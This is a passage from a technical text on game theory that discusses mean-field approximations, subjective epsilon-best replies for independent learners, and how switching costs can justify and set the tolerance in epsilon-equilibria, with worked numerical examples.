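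In *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026), the equilibrium specifies what share of the population uses each deterministic policy. If N players split among these policies in the same proportions, up to rounding, their policies form an approximate equilibrium of the discounted game for large N, so players need not all randomise in the same way.

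How large N has to be depends on whether the game dampens or amplifies fluctuations. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) proves that the approximation can be poor if the only assumption is that payoffs and transitions change at most in proportion to changes in the population distribution. As a rough illustration, suppose any departure from the predicted distribution doubles at each stage. With a million players, a typical random fluctuation of 0.0005 grows to about one half in ten stages, and quadrupling the number of players delays this by only one stage. At β = 0.9, the stages after the tenth still carry 35% of the total weight. The paper also proves that solving mean-field games under the same assumption is PPAD-complete, so a large population does not always make the computation easier.

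### Judging a reply from what a player observes

In *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022) prove that the games they study, which can have any finite number of players, have an exact stationary equilibrium in which all players use the same policy, provided each player sees its own state and the exact population distribution. No player can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state. But such a policy needs an entry for every possible distribution. With 100 players and ten individual states, there are more than four trillion distributions, whereas a policy based only on a player's own state needs ten entries.

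Players who observe less can still judge their policies by treating what they observe as if it were the full state. Each player runs Q-learning on its observations and keeps a similar running estimate of its own policy's cost. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge if all players keep their policies fixed and try every action, and if the long-run frequencies of states settle down. Write W(y, b) for the limiting value of action b after observation y, and V(y) for the limiting cost of the player's own policy. The policy is a *subjective epsilon-best reply* if

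V(y) ≤ min over b of W(y, b) + ε for every observation y.

In a *subjective epsilon-equilibrium*, every player's policy passes this test. Players can run the test on their own data, without knowing the game or seeing what the others do.

The subjective and true tests agree if players see the full state. They also agree if each player sees its own state and the population distribution, and all the other players use the same policy. Otherwise, they can differ greatly. In the earlier example, a player has to match a hidden phase that alternates between 0 and 1. Each action matches half the time over the long run, so at β = 0.9 the player estimates a cost of 5 for both actions, and any fixed mix of the two passes the subjective test with ε = 0. But the player could reduce its total cost to 1/2 by remembering its past costs, so the true loss is at least 4.5.

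The drivers' game has a milder version of the same problem. With 100 drivers, a driver who observes only their own road finds a subjective loss below 0.003 in normalised cost. They could do better by remembering recent costs on road 1, which show how crowded it is. The estimates are also long-run averages, so they don't reflect the loss of 0.145 that occurs while a crowd that started on road 1 disperses.

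Yongacoglu and colleagues accept that a subjective best reply can have a true loss above ε. They value the concept as a prediction of where simple learners stop, because a player who believes its policy is good enough has no reason to change it. They prove that subjective ε-equilibria exist for every positive ε when players see the population distribution. It is an open question whether these equilibria always exist when players see only their own state.

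### When switching costs more than it gains

Finding and adopting a better policy takes time, effort or money. Suppose each player i already has a policy π_i and must incur a one-off cost k_i to replace it. Replacing it is worthwhile only if the player's loss exceeds k_i. If all players have the same switching cost k, an epsilon-equilibrium with ε = k is an exact equilibrium of the game that includes this cost.

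The right scale for ε depends on whether switching to a better policy has a one-off cost or a cost at every stage. We should compare a one-off cost with the total discounted loss from not switching. In the shared network, a user who is heavy 5% of the time loses 0.4 in total at β = 0.9 and 4.9 at β = 0.99, so a one-off cost of 0.5 deters only the less patient user from switching. If the better policy instead requires an extra fee at every stage, we should compare that fee with the normalised loss, which is 0.04 for the less patient user and 0.049 for the more patient one.

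Deliberation costs, by contrast, justify a limit only on the loss a player expects, not on its actual loss, because the player has to decide whether to look for a better policy before knowing how much it would gain. Suppose a player thinks there is a 5% chance that its loss is 10, and that otherwise its loss is zero. The expected gain from investigating is 0.5, so if investigating would reduce its payoff by 0.6, the player should not investigate, even though its actual loss may be 10.

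### Choosing epsilon

One objection is that the analyst chooses ε, and can make any behaviour look like an equilibrium by choosing a large enough value. The analyst can avoid this choice by reporting the size of each player's loss instead of whether it passes a threshold, or can set ε from a measured switching cost, such as the price of reconfiguring a network user's software. The cost must be measured independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain, because a high switching cost inferred from the fact that nobody switched will always be consistent with that fact.

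If we measure the switching cost independently, we can test whether it explains why users don't change their behavior. Suppose reconfiguring costs 0.5 and β = 0.9. A user who is heavy with constant probability p loses 8p, so only values of p up to 1/16 should persist. If we find users who are heavy 30% of the time, their loss is 2.4, well above 0.5, and the switching cost does not explain why they carry on.

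A measured switching cost also helps decide whether a model is accurate enough. At β = 0.9, the errors in the machine example allow a normalised loss of up to 0.11, or 1.1 in total. If switching costs more than 1.1, the player has no reason to switch even in the worst case. If it costs 0.5, the player needs better estimates to be sure whether switching is worthwhile.

A second objection is that there may be too many epsilon-equilibria to predict anything. In the prisoner's dilemma with a gain of 0.01 from defecting, a tolerance of 0.1 admits every stationary joint policy. The analyst can look for conclusions that hold across the whole set. In the shared network with ε = 0.5, each user's total cost from a clear start lies between 10 and about 11.6 in every epsilon-equilibrium where both users choose heavy use with constant probabilities. This range is a useful prediction, even though it doesn't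 identify a single policy. The prisoner's dilemma allows no similar prediction, since total costs there range from 9.9 to 20.1.

Switching costs can also narrow the set by making past behaviour relevant. Suppose the network users are always light and the cost of congestion, c, gradually falls from 4. Heavy use saves 1 and adds a discounted cost of 0.45c, so always-light loses 10 − 4.5c once c is below about 2.22. With a switching cost of 0.5, the users change to heavy use only when c falls below about 2.11. If c later rises, they return to light use only when it exceeds about 2.33. Both policies can persist only when c is between these two thresholds, where the users' history determines which one they follow.

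The third objection is that a player who notices a gain may take it, as in the last stage of the finite cartel. If taking it is free, there is no good reply. A switching cost at least as large as the gain answers the objection, but the cost may not last. Software that updates policies automatically can remove it, and one payment may cover many games at once. A company that loses 0.4 on each of 1,000 network links would pay 0.5 for a program that fixes them all.

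A player without a switching cost can also raise the other players' costs by far more than ε. In the prisoner's dilemma where both players always cooperate, a player who starts defecting saves only 0.1 in total but raises the other's cost from 10 to 20.1. The other player could then save only 0.1 by defecting too, so a switching cost of just 0.2 would keep it cooperating at about twice its original cost.
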